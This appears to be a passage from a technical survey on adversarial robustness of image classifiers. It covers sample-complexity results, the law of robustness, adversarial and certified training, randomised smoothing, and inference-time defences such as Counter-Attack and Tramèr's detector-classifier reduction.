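Exponential requirements can also arise from a different definition of an adversarial example. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip, even for simple rules and natural distributions. Suppose a string of random bits has label 1 only if 40 particular bits are all 1. Only one string in 2⁴⁰ has label 1, so a learner that always answers "0" is almost never wrong. But an attacker who may flip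 20 bits can change the label of more than half of all strings to 1. To classify the altered strings correctly, the learner has to know which 40 bits matter, and it would need about a trillion examples to see a single string with label 1.

In this example the attacker changes the true label, and the classifier errs by keeping the old one. Under the definition used for image benchmarks, the altered input keeps its original label, so a classifier that always answers "0" would be robust on nearly every string. The same work gives efficient robust learning algorithms for several kinds of rule when the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

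### Robust learning at no extra cost

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict the idea that robustness needs more data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* and Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* both measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, a learner can reach robust error η with about v/η examples. Ordinary learning needs just as many in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Earlier bounds for robust learning could grow exponentially with v.

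Both methods train many classifiers on random selections of the training data, each time choosing one that makes the fewest robust errors, and then take a majority vote. Each classifier may have an adversarial example near most inputs, but these examples differ between classifiers. Any single perturbation therefore fools only a small share of the classifiers, and the vote is usually right.

These results fit with the others because they make different assumptions:

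| Result | Task | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Gaussian clouds with an unknown centre | 1 example | about ε²√d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Some classifier in a finite set F is robust | at most about log\|F\| | at most about log\|F\| |
| Prach and Lampert | Arbitrary labels with a giveaway coordinate | none | exponential in d |
| Montasser | Some classifier in a class of VC dimension v is robust | about v in the worst case | about v |

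Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d. On the hardest distributions, ordinary and robust learning both need a number of examples proportional to d. The Gaussian task is unusually easy for ordinary learning, and even robust learning needs fewer examples on it than in this worst case. Schmidt and colleagues can therefore find a gap between the two on one distribution, even though both need the same number of examples in the worst case.

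In Prach and Lampert's task, ordinary learning is easy because one simple classifier, which reads the last coordinate, works for every φ, but that classifier isn't robust. A class that includes a robust classifier for every φ can label all 2^(d−1) combinations in every possible way, so its VC dimension is 2^(d−1). By the 2026 theorems, learning such a class also requires exponentially many examples. The theorems relate robust learning to ordinary learning of the same class, whereas practitioners compare the robustness they want with the ordinary accuracy they already have. For photographs, nobody knows how rich a class must be to contain a robust classifier.

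The theorems also depend on the vote. Standard adversarial training outputs one network from the class it searches, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that learners of this kind can fail even when v = 1. The vote may require a very large number of training runs. Montasser constructs classes for which any learner that relies on robust training as a subroutine must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, however many examples it has. With fewer runs, its robust error is sometimes above 20%. For linear classifiers, a number of runs proportional to v is enough. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* raises the open question of whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve robust accuracy in practice.

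### The law of robustness

A network may also need to be much larger to be robust than to be accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks with p parameters that fit n training examples in d dimensions. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to its input. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that

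Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd / p)

A small constant limits what an attacker can do, so smoothness requires about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072:

| Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 154 million | 1 |

In principle, a model can memorise the labels of n training examples with on the order of n parameters, but memorising them smoothly can require about d times as many, where d is the dimension of the inputs.

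The law assumes that the labels contain noise and that the network fits them more closely than it could without memorising some of that noise, but CIFAR-10's labels are mostly correct. It also assumes that the data are concentrated in the way described above. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, so the true requirement is probably much lower than the table indicates. Even a large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable on typical inputs, because the network's output might change sharply only around inputs that don't resemble photographs.

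Prach and Lampert tested directly whether their networks were too small. They used networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If such a network's score for the correct label exceeds every other score by more than √2 · ε, the predicted label can't change within Euclidean distance ε of the input. The certified accuracies they report are therefore lower bounds on robust accuracy.

After 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, these networks classified almost all of them correctly, with certified robustness. One network did so even for perturbations of length 1. They did much worse on test images at every radius. The networks were therefore large enough to be robust on the images they had seen, but they generalised poorly. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become useful once there is much more data to fit.

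The networks' architecture was not the limit either. Prach and Lampert built one architecture and trained it with two different loss functions. With the first, it classified 93.2% of unaltered test images correctly, and with the second, it reached a certified robust accuracy of 61.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. They couldn't get both results from the same trained network.

### What more data and more computing achieve

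Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller ones so that total computing stayed the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. More computing on the same images also helped, but much less, and its benefit levelled off. MNIST and CIFAR-100 fitted the same general pattern, in which robust accuracy first stays near chance, then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and finally flattens.

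They also looked in real images for a counterpart to their giveaway coordinate. They split the images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation across the dataset. The components after the first 512 account for only about 2% of the variation, too little for a robust classifier to use, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classified about 85% of test images correctly. An ordinary network trained on the first 16 components, which account for 72% of the variation, fitted the training images almost perfectly but classified only about 43% of test images correctly.

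When Prach and Lampert combined the first 16 components with those after 512, ordinary accuracy was 86% but robust accuracy was only 35%. CIFAR-10 therefore contains weak signals that generalise well and strong ones that generalise poorly, as in the constructed task. But the experiment exaggerates the resemblance because it left out components 17 to 512. A robust network does far better with all the components present, so real images also contain robust signals that a network can learn.

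Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the harder standard setting, has risen substantially since Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018. Bartoldson and colleagues modelled how it depends on network size, the number of images and the quality of generated images, and used the results to train a network that reached about 74%, roughly three points above the previous record. By the end of 2024, the best result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the attacks of Croce and Hein, was about 75%. Amini and colleagues reached it in *MeanSparse* (2024) by suppressing small variations in a trained network's internal values. The best networks classify about 94% of unaltered images correctly, so attacks cause additional errors on about a fifth of all test images.

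Robust accuracy also changes gradually with the radius. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, attacked one of the best networks trained without external data:

| ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85% |
| 4/255 | 79% |
| 10/255 | 59% |
| 13/255 | 44% |

These upper bounds give no sign of a radius at which robustness suddenly becomes impossible.

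### Data or computation?

Tramèr argued in 2022 that growing evidence suggests that data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. One reason was the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which holds for learners with unlimited computing. Another was an experiment in the same work, in which adversarial training achieved nearly 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but only 47% on test images. If training already succeeds on the data it has, more computing can improve little there. Tramèr said he didn't know whether computing power could help in another way, such as through enormously larger networks.

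Later results mostly support him. The training accuracy he cited was measured with attacks, which might have missed some adversarial examples, but Prach and Lampert's networks fit the training images with certified robustness, which doesn't depend on attacks. This counts against Marro and Lombardi's explanation that the obstacle is finding parameters that are robust on given inputs, because researchers can find such parameters for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once.

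Extra data steadily improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas no feasible amount of it helps an efficient learner in the learning tasks constructed by Bubeck and colleagues and by Degwekar and colleagues. At least some of the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy is therefore unlike the gap in the hardness theorems. A good fit on the training images doesn't show such a difference, because a learner could memorise training examples in those tasks too.

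Data and computing are hard to separate at a large scale. If each doubling of the data adds five points, gaining 20 points takes 16 times as many images, and training on them takes more computing. As Prach and Lampert point out, a task that needs exponentially many examples also needs exponential computing. They cite Bartoldson and colleagues as saying that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take much more computing than training recent large language models. This is a computational obstacle in practice, but it arises because present methods improve slowly as data and computing increase, and no one has proved that other methods would face it too.

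The extra images behind recent records are synthetic, produced by generators. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained their generators only on the original training set, so the generators contain no information about photographs beyond those 50,000 images and the assumptions built into their design. If their output makes a classifier more robust, adversarial training on the original images alone had failed to extract something useful from them. That part of the shortfall was due to the training method, and additional computation reduced it without any new photographs.

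## Defences that have held, and how they avoid the hard problem

Adversarial training and certified defences have survived years of attacks, although the hardness theorems apply to them as much as to the defences that failed. None of them solves the problem in the theorems. Computing the worst loss in a perturbation ball exactly is intractable for some networks, but one can cheaply compute something below it and something above it:

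loss found by an attack ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ bound that covers the whole ball

Adversarial training minimises the loss on examples found by an attack. Certified training usually minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, either alone or mixed with other losses. Other certified defences change the classifier so that a certificate is easy to calculate.

### Adversarial training under stronger attacks

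Adversarial training depends on PGD, which can miss adversarial examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small network with 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts, starting from an image of an eight, and found no adversarial example. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same perturbation limit that the network labelled "two".

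If such cases were common in adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks would have made their measured robust accuracy collapse, but this has not happened. The 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked the network. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. On the networks of Mądry and colleagues, it almost always found more adversarial examples than PGD with a fixed step size, but Croce and Hein still described adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

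The method also holds up when other researchers train new networks with it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and tested it at ε = 8/255 with the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein had assembled. Its robust accuracy was 42%. Mądry and colleagues used a different network, so the lower figure doesn't measure a decline, and it is still far from the collapse of the purification defence at the same radius. Adversarial training therefore needs only approximate answers to an NP-complete problem.

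### Interval bound propagation

Certified training uses a calculation that covers the whole ball at once. The simplest is interval bound propagation, a cruder form of the bound propagation that exact verifiers use. Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and may vary by up to r on either side. The weighted sums then satisfy

midpoints = Wμ + b

half-widths = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both limits gives the limits on its output.

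Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = u₁ − u₂ − 0.5

It answers "seven" if the score is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the units output 1 and 0.2, so the score is 0.3. The limits for two radii are:

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| u₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
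| u₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Lower limit on the score | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| True minimum of the score | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.05 the lower limit is positive, which proves the network is locally robust. At ε = 0.1 the network is still robust, but the calculation can't prove it because it combines the lowest value of u₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest value of u₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, even though no single input can produce both. In this example the method certifies radii up to 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

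For training, Gowal and colleagues take the worst combination of limits, with the correct label's score at its lowest and every other score at its highest, and put these scores into the ordinary loss. The result is at least as large as the worst loss in the ball. They then minimise

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lowers κ to about ½ and raises ε to its target. Calculating the limits takes about as much computation as running the network twice. There is no longer an inner maximisation, so training is again a single minimisation that ordinary gradient descent can handle.

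The defender now asks whether some θ has a bound that proves robustness. This question is in NP instead of Σ₂ᴾ because the bound is quick to calculate, but the answer may be "no" even when a robust θ exists.

Interval limits are often useless on a network trained without them. Gowal and colleagues found that training with them adapts the network so that the limits become much tighter. The example above shows one way this can happen. Near the input (0.6, 0.4), the score equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which a network could compute with the single unit ReLU(2x₂). The interval calculation would then be exact and certify every radius up to 0.15. But this simpler network ignores x₁, which the original uses whenever x₁ is smaller than x₂. A network that is easy to certify may therefore ignore information that would help it classify other inputs.

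### Networks that cannot magnify a change

Prach and Lampert instead restricted the architecture so that the network can't increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs. A single run of the network then gives a certified radius. The guarantee holds for any weights the architecture allows, so training doesn't need an inner search either.

Requiring a convolution to preserve distances severely limits what it can do. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a convolution on a single-channel image with wrap-around borders preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Such a convolution can't detect an edge by subtracting neighbouring pixels, as an ordinary one can. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts different groups of channels in different directions, mixes them with orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, and takes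 the absolute values of some of the results.

Earlier networks of this kind gained little from extra size. LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters, and its larger versions certify more images than its smaller ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, in contrast, works with any network. It takes a base classifier f and builds a new classifier g, which outputs the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how robust g must be. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every input within Euclidean distance

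R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p.

For example, let σ = 0.5, and suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog". Every other label then has a probability of at most 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Within this radius, an attacker could change 1,000 pixel values by about 5 brightness steps each, or all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture by less than half a step each. The certificate therefore guarantees little against the ℓ∞ attacks common in benchmarks.

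The proof asks how badly f could behave, given only that it labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog". When the attacker moves x by a vector δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The share labelled "dog" falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even then it is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With ‖δ‖ = 0.5 this is Φ(0.28), or about 61%, so "dog" still wins. When ‖δ‖ = 0.64, it falls to 50%. The argument assumes nothing about f, so it applies even to networks far too large for an exact verifier. Cohen and colleagues thought sophisticated reasoning about such a network's decision boundaries was probably infeasible, and offered smoothing as a way to avoid it.

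Smoothing does not make f itself robust. A certificate for g requires sampling because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if f gives every copy the same label, this number of samples can't certify a radius beyond about 3.8σ. Each certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. The sampling happens at inference time, but the theorem accounts for it, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing how it is done.

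*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, rates this type of bound the best-performing for smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network makes certification nearly ten times faster.

The main difficulty is that f must classify noisy images well. The 2026 work lists results for an earlier version of smoothing that uses Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, it certified 60.4% of images if the base network had trained on noisy images, but only 12.8% if it had not. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Cohen and colleagues reported the following trade-off on ImageNet:

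| Euclidean radius | Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

### Classifiers with exact solutions

Some simple classifiers require no approximation. The worst change that an ℓ∞-bounded perturbation can make to a linear classifier's score has an exact formula, so a linear program can find a linear classifier that labels every training example correctly throughout the ℓ∞ ball around that example, if such a classifier exists.

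If noise in the labels means that no halfspace classifies every example correctly, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard with or without an attacker. Requiring robustness adds little to the difficulty of learning a halfspace in these cases.

For classifiers based on the sign of a quadratic polynomial, finding the worst perturbation in a Euclidean ball is still easy, even though the polynomial may have several peaks. In an ℓ∞ ball it is NP-hard, so the efficient algorithm that Awasthi and colleagues published in 2019 has to leave a gap between the radius it certifies and the radius at which it finds an adversarial example. They also proved that learning a robust quadratic classifier is hard in the worst case, whereas without an attacker, a linear program finds a perfect quadratic classifier whenever one exists. An efficient attack or certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that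 robust learning is efficient.

Changing the norm and the loss can make the learning problem easy again. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, study two-layer networks whose units apply σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, which roughly approximates a ReLU. The output of such a network is a quadratic polynomial in its input x, however many units it has. With Euclidean perturbations, the lowest score in each ball can be expressed through constraints on matrices, which turns adversarial training into a convex problem. Solving it gives the best weights for the original problem if the network is wide enough, and 2(d + 1) units are always enough for d inputs. This problem minimises a convex loss, whereas the hard learning problem of Awasthi and colleagues minimises the number of mistakes.

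On a small breast-cancer dataset, the robust version kept 76% accuracy under the largest attack, compared with 15% for a network trained without an attacker. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, so a stronger one might lower both figures. For ReLU networks, the corresponding convex problem has a separate set of variables for each pattern of active and inactive units on the training data. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data, so Kuelbs and colleagues use only a sample of them and lose the guarantee of finding the best weights.

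These results show that handling the "for all" in robust training doesn't always take a lot of computation. They don't help much with photographs, because a quadratic polynomial of the pixels is a poor image classifier.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The best recent methods based on interval bounds minimise a mixture of an attack's loss and the interval loss. The mixture isn't a valid bound on the worst loss, so an exact verifier has to supply the certificates after training. In a variant called AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network with PGD, then train a "student" whose outputs on attacked images should match the teacher's outputs on the originals. The interval loss makes the student easier to verify.

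The table compares AD-CERT with LipNeXt and SortNet. Like LipNeXt, SortNet is an architecture that cannot magnify changes, and Melis and colleagues list its figures. The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 use extra generated images.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
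| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's high certified accuracy at 36/255 is partly due to the small radius. A Euclidean change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by less than one brightness step. On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported for smoothing in 2019, although they tested only 500 images. Unlike LipNeXt's certificates, each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

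Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues raised it from about 22% to 32% in 2018. Since then, methods based on interval bounds have added less than four points, mostly through better versions of interval bound propagation, which now reaches 35.3%. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave several methods the same tuning and concluded that performance at larger radii had stalled.

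Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Every method did worse when Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead. The robustness of certified defences can therefore be overestimated too, though less seriously. The share of new images that the network would classify robustly may be lower than published, but an attack can't overturn a certificate for an image that a sound verifier has checked.

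### Whether lost accuracy is the price

All these defences are compatible with the worst-case hardness theorems, which rule out an efficient method that is exact for every network. The theorems still allow useful robustness from efficient methods that are approximate, that decline to certify some robust inputs, or that work only for certain classifiers.

Someone who accepts the hardness explanation can reply that the price shows up as lost accuracy. Quick bounds are loose and reject some networks that are in fact robust, and the networks that pass are worse classifiers. The teachers and students of Melis and colleagues are a good test of this, because they share an architecture. On CIFAR-10 their accuracies were:

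| Radius (ℓ∞) | Network | Ordinary | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The zeros are rough estimates. The verifier failed on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, but that would happen about a third of the time even if it could certify 10% of images. Still, part of the evidence fits the reply. Adversarial training clearly leaves networks that are hard to verify, and making them verifiable greatly reduces their ordinary accuracy. The loss is greater at the larger radius, where the limits are looser.

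The loss of robust accuracy is much smaller. At 8/255, the student's accuracy under attack is 5.3 points below the teacher's. The gap between the best certified accuracy, about 40%, and the best robust accuracy measured by attacks, about 75%, is therefore a misleading measure of how much robust accuracy is lost by making a network certifiable. The networks that reach 75% are much larger and were trained on millions of generated images, whereas the interval methods use a seven-layer network and the original data.

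The verifier's looseness explains almost none of the student's shortfall. The student's true robust accuracy on the test images must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%, so even a perfect verifier would raise its verified accuracy by less than one percentage point. If making a network verifiable has a downside, it arises during training, which produces a less robust and less accurate network.

Using tighter bounds in training does not recover the lost accuracy either. Melis and colleagues report that it consistently gives worse results than training with loose intervals. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. If the main obstacle were the computation needed for accurate bounds, doing that computation ought to help. The difficulty may still be computational, but it would then lie in the search over parameters, and the theorems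 establish little about that search when all of a network's weights are free to vary.

A ceiling shared by all methods would be better evidence of hardness. Interval methods seem to share one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where six of them certify between 35.2% and 35.9% of images. But SortNet exceeds it with a different architecture, so the ceiling comes from interval training of ReLU networks, not from the task.

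LipNeXt's results suggest that data and network size matter here as well. Without generated images, doubling the network's width on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, a still larger network reached 81.7% and 55.8%. Part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from certification therefore came from a shortage of training data.

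Hardness could still contribute by keeping certified networks small. The errors of interval bounds grow with depth, so the bounds are difficult to apply to the large networks that are most accurate under attack. But no theorem predicts how much accuracy on photographs we must lose by using a bound that is quick to compute, so the explanation is equally consistent with a gap of 5 points or 35.

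## Defences that do their work at inference time

The Σ₂ᴾ theorem covers only defences that fix a network's parameters before any input arrives. If the hardness of robust training were the main reason defences fail, a defence that does its computation after the input arrives might do better. In theory one such defence does, but it has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input. Researchers have built and tested inference-time defences that need less computation, and most of those have failed too.

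### Counter-Attack

In Marro and Lombardi's defence, Counter-Attack, the defender attacks each input by searching within distance ε of it for a point that the network labels differently. If the attack succeeds, the defender flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower, more robust classifier, such as a person. If the attack fails, the defender returns the network's label.

With an exact attack, no change of size ε or less can replace the network's label with a different one without raising a flag. Suppose an attacker changes x to x′, which lies within ε of x and has a different label. Distance is the same in both directions, so x also lies within ε of x′. The defender's attack on x′ will therefore find x, or some other point with a different label, and flag x′. This works for any classifier, however it was trained. (The printed theorem covers attacks with a radius "greater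 than or equal to ε", but the argument needs "at most ε".)

For example, if a classifier labels a number "B" when it is at least 0.5 and "A" otherwise, and ε = 0.1, Counter-Attack flags every number from 0.4 up to, but not including, 0.6. An attacker who starts at 0.35 and wants the label B without being flagged therefore has to reach 0.6 instead of 0.5, a change of 0.25 instead of 0.15. But Counter-Attack also flags 0.45 when nobody has tampered with it.

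An attacker who may make changes up to a larger radius ε′ has to solve this problem:

Is there an x′ in B(x, ε′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and, for every x″ in B(x′, ε), f(x″) = f(x′)?

To evade Counter-Attack, the attacker needs an input whose wrong label holds throughout a ball around it; otherwise the defender will flag the input. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. This reverses the positions in training, where the defender faces the "there is ... for all" problem and the attacker faces an NP problem.

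A small construction shows where the hardness comes from. Let ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, and take a formula R(θ, y). Each input coordinate starts at ½ and stands for one variable, which is true if the coordinate is above ½ and false otherwise. The classifier outputs 1 if every θ coordinate is at least 0.2 away from ½, every y coordinate is within 0.1 of ½, and R is false, and it outputs 0 otherwise. To find a point whose whole ε-ball has label 1, the attacker must move every θ coordinate up or down by the full 0.3 and leave every y coordinate at ½. The ball around that point fixes the θ variables but contains every setting of the y variables. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when some θ makes R false for every y, which is the same game the defender had to win in the theorem on training.

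A fast defence can't achieve this reversal. Marro and Lombardi also show that attacking any polynomial-time classifier is in NP. Assuming that NP and Σ₂ᴾ differ, the attacker's problem can therefore be Σ₂ᴾ-hard only if running the defence is hard too. The reversal is also a worst-case result. In the example with numbers, 0.6 is obviously the point to aim for, and Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool whenever ε′ is much larger than ε.

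### What the check costs

Counter-Attack accepts an unaltered input only if the network is locally robust there, so the share of unaltered inputs it labels correctly equals the network's robust accuracy at radius ε. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy of about zero at 8/255, so Counter-Attack would flag almost every image that they classify correctly. Even with the best adversarially trained networks, which have about 94% ordinary and 75% robust accuracy, it would label at most about 75% of unaltered images correctly and flag at least 19% that the network alone would get right.

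The robustness a network gains in training thus determines how useful the defence is, and Marro and Lombardi present the defence as a complement to robust training. It avoids wrong answers by refusing to answer, so users who need an answer to every input still need a robust network.

The check also takes a lot of computation, since exact attacks don't always finish even on the tiny networks of the UG100 experiment. A defender could use a heuristic attack instead. Every flag would still be justified, because the attack would have found a real adversarial example, but the defender would accept some inputs at which the network is not locally robust. A method that calculates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example would never accept such an input, but it would flag some inputs at which the network is locally robust.

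Marro and Lombardi think that heuristic attacks may be good enough, because their errors are predictable enough to correct. In their experiment, the best pools of three attacks explained between 93.5% and 99.3% of the variation in the true distances, depending on the dataset and settings. But they measured this on ordinary test images. An attacker who knows about the check can try to find and submit a wrongly labelled point on which the defender's attack fails. The experiment included no such points, so it can't show how reliable a heuristic version of Counter-Attack would be.

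### Detection and classification

Counter-Attack is a kind of detector, since it may reject an altered input instead of labelling it correctly. Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, detection is easier than robust classification only by a factor of two in the radius within which inputs may be altered. Researchers have often assumed that the difference is larger.

Call a detector robust at x with radius ε if it labels x correctly and, everywhere within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at radius ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

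1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a point that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that point.

Suppose x̂ lies within ε/2 of the original input x. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance of x, so the classifier's answer is correct.

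Error-correcting codes work the same way. If 000 and 111 are the only valid messages, a receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. If at most one bit has flipped, the receiver can also correct the error. For example, 010 is invalid, and the only valid message one flip away is 000.

The classifier is impractical because it has to find a point that the detector accepts, which can be intractable when the detector is a neural network, as it usually is. But the construction needs no training data beyond what was used to train the detector.

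Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at radius ε/2 gives a detector robust at radius ε. The detector is Counter-Attack with a search radius of ε/2. Suppose it accepted an altered input x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of x̂ would then have that wrong label. But the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier gives the correct label to every point within ε/2 of x, which is a contradiction. Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a midpoint, which exists for real-valued inputs under the usual norms but not for two bit strings that differ in a single bit.

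The same argument shows that Counter-Attack protects some inputs better than its theorem guarantees. If an unaltered input passes a check of radius ε, an attacker needs a change of more than 2ε to get a different label accepted. In the example with numbers, 0.35 passes the check with ε = 0.1, and the attacker needs a change of 0.25.

For photographs, the gain would be useful but limited. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr attacked had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 must lie between those figures. An exact check of radius 4/255 would bring the accuracy at 8/255 to 79% if rejecting an altered image counts as a success.

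The reduction also helps to separate a shortage of data from computational hardness. If there are too few images for any algorithm to learn a classifier robust at ε/2, there are also too few to learn a detector robust at ε. Tramèr points out that computational hardness doesn't carry over like this. An efficient detector for the tasks of Bubeck and colleagues would imply only a slow robust classifier, which those tasks already have. So if computation were the only obstacle for photographs, an efficient robust detector might still exist. The failure of so many detectors fits a shortage of data somewhat better than it fits computational hardness, although the detectors may just have been badly designed.

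### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr used his theorem to test the claims made for 14 published detectors. For each claim of robust detection at radius ε, he looked up how well the best available classifiers did at ε/2. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted their sum from 100%. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector was paired with a classifier that got 5% of unaltered images wrong. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of unaltered images, so its claimed accuracy was at least 56%.

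For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known. These are some of the claims he examined:

| Dataset | Norm and radius ε | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
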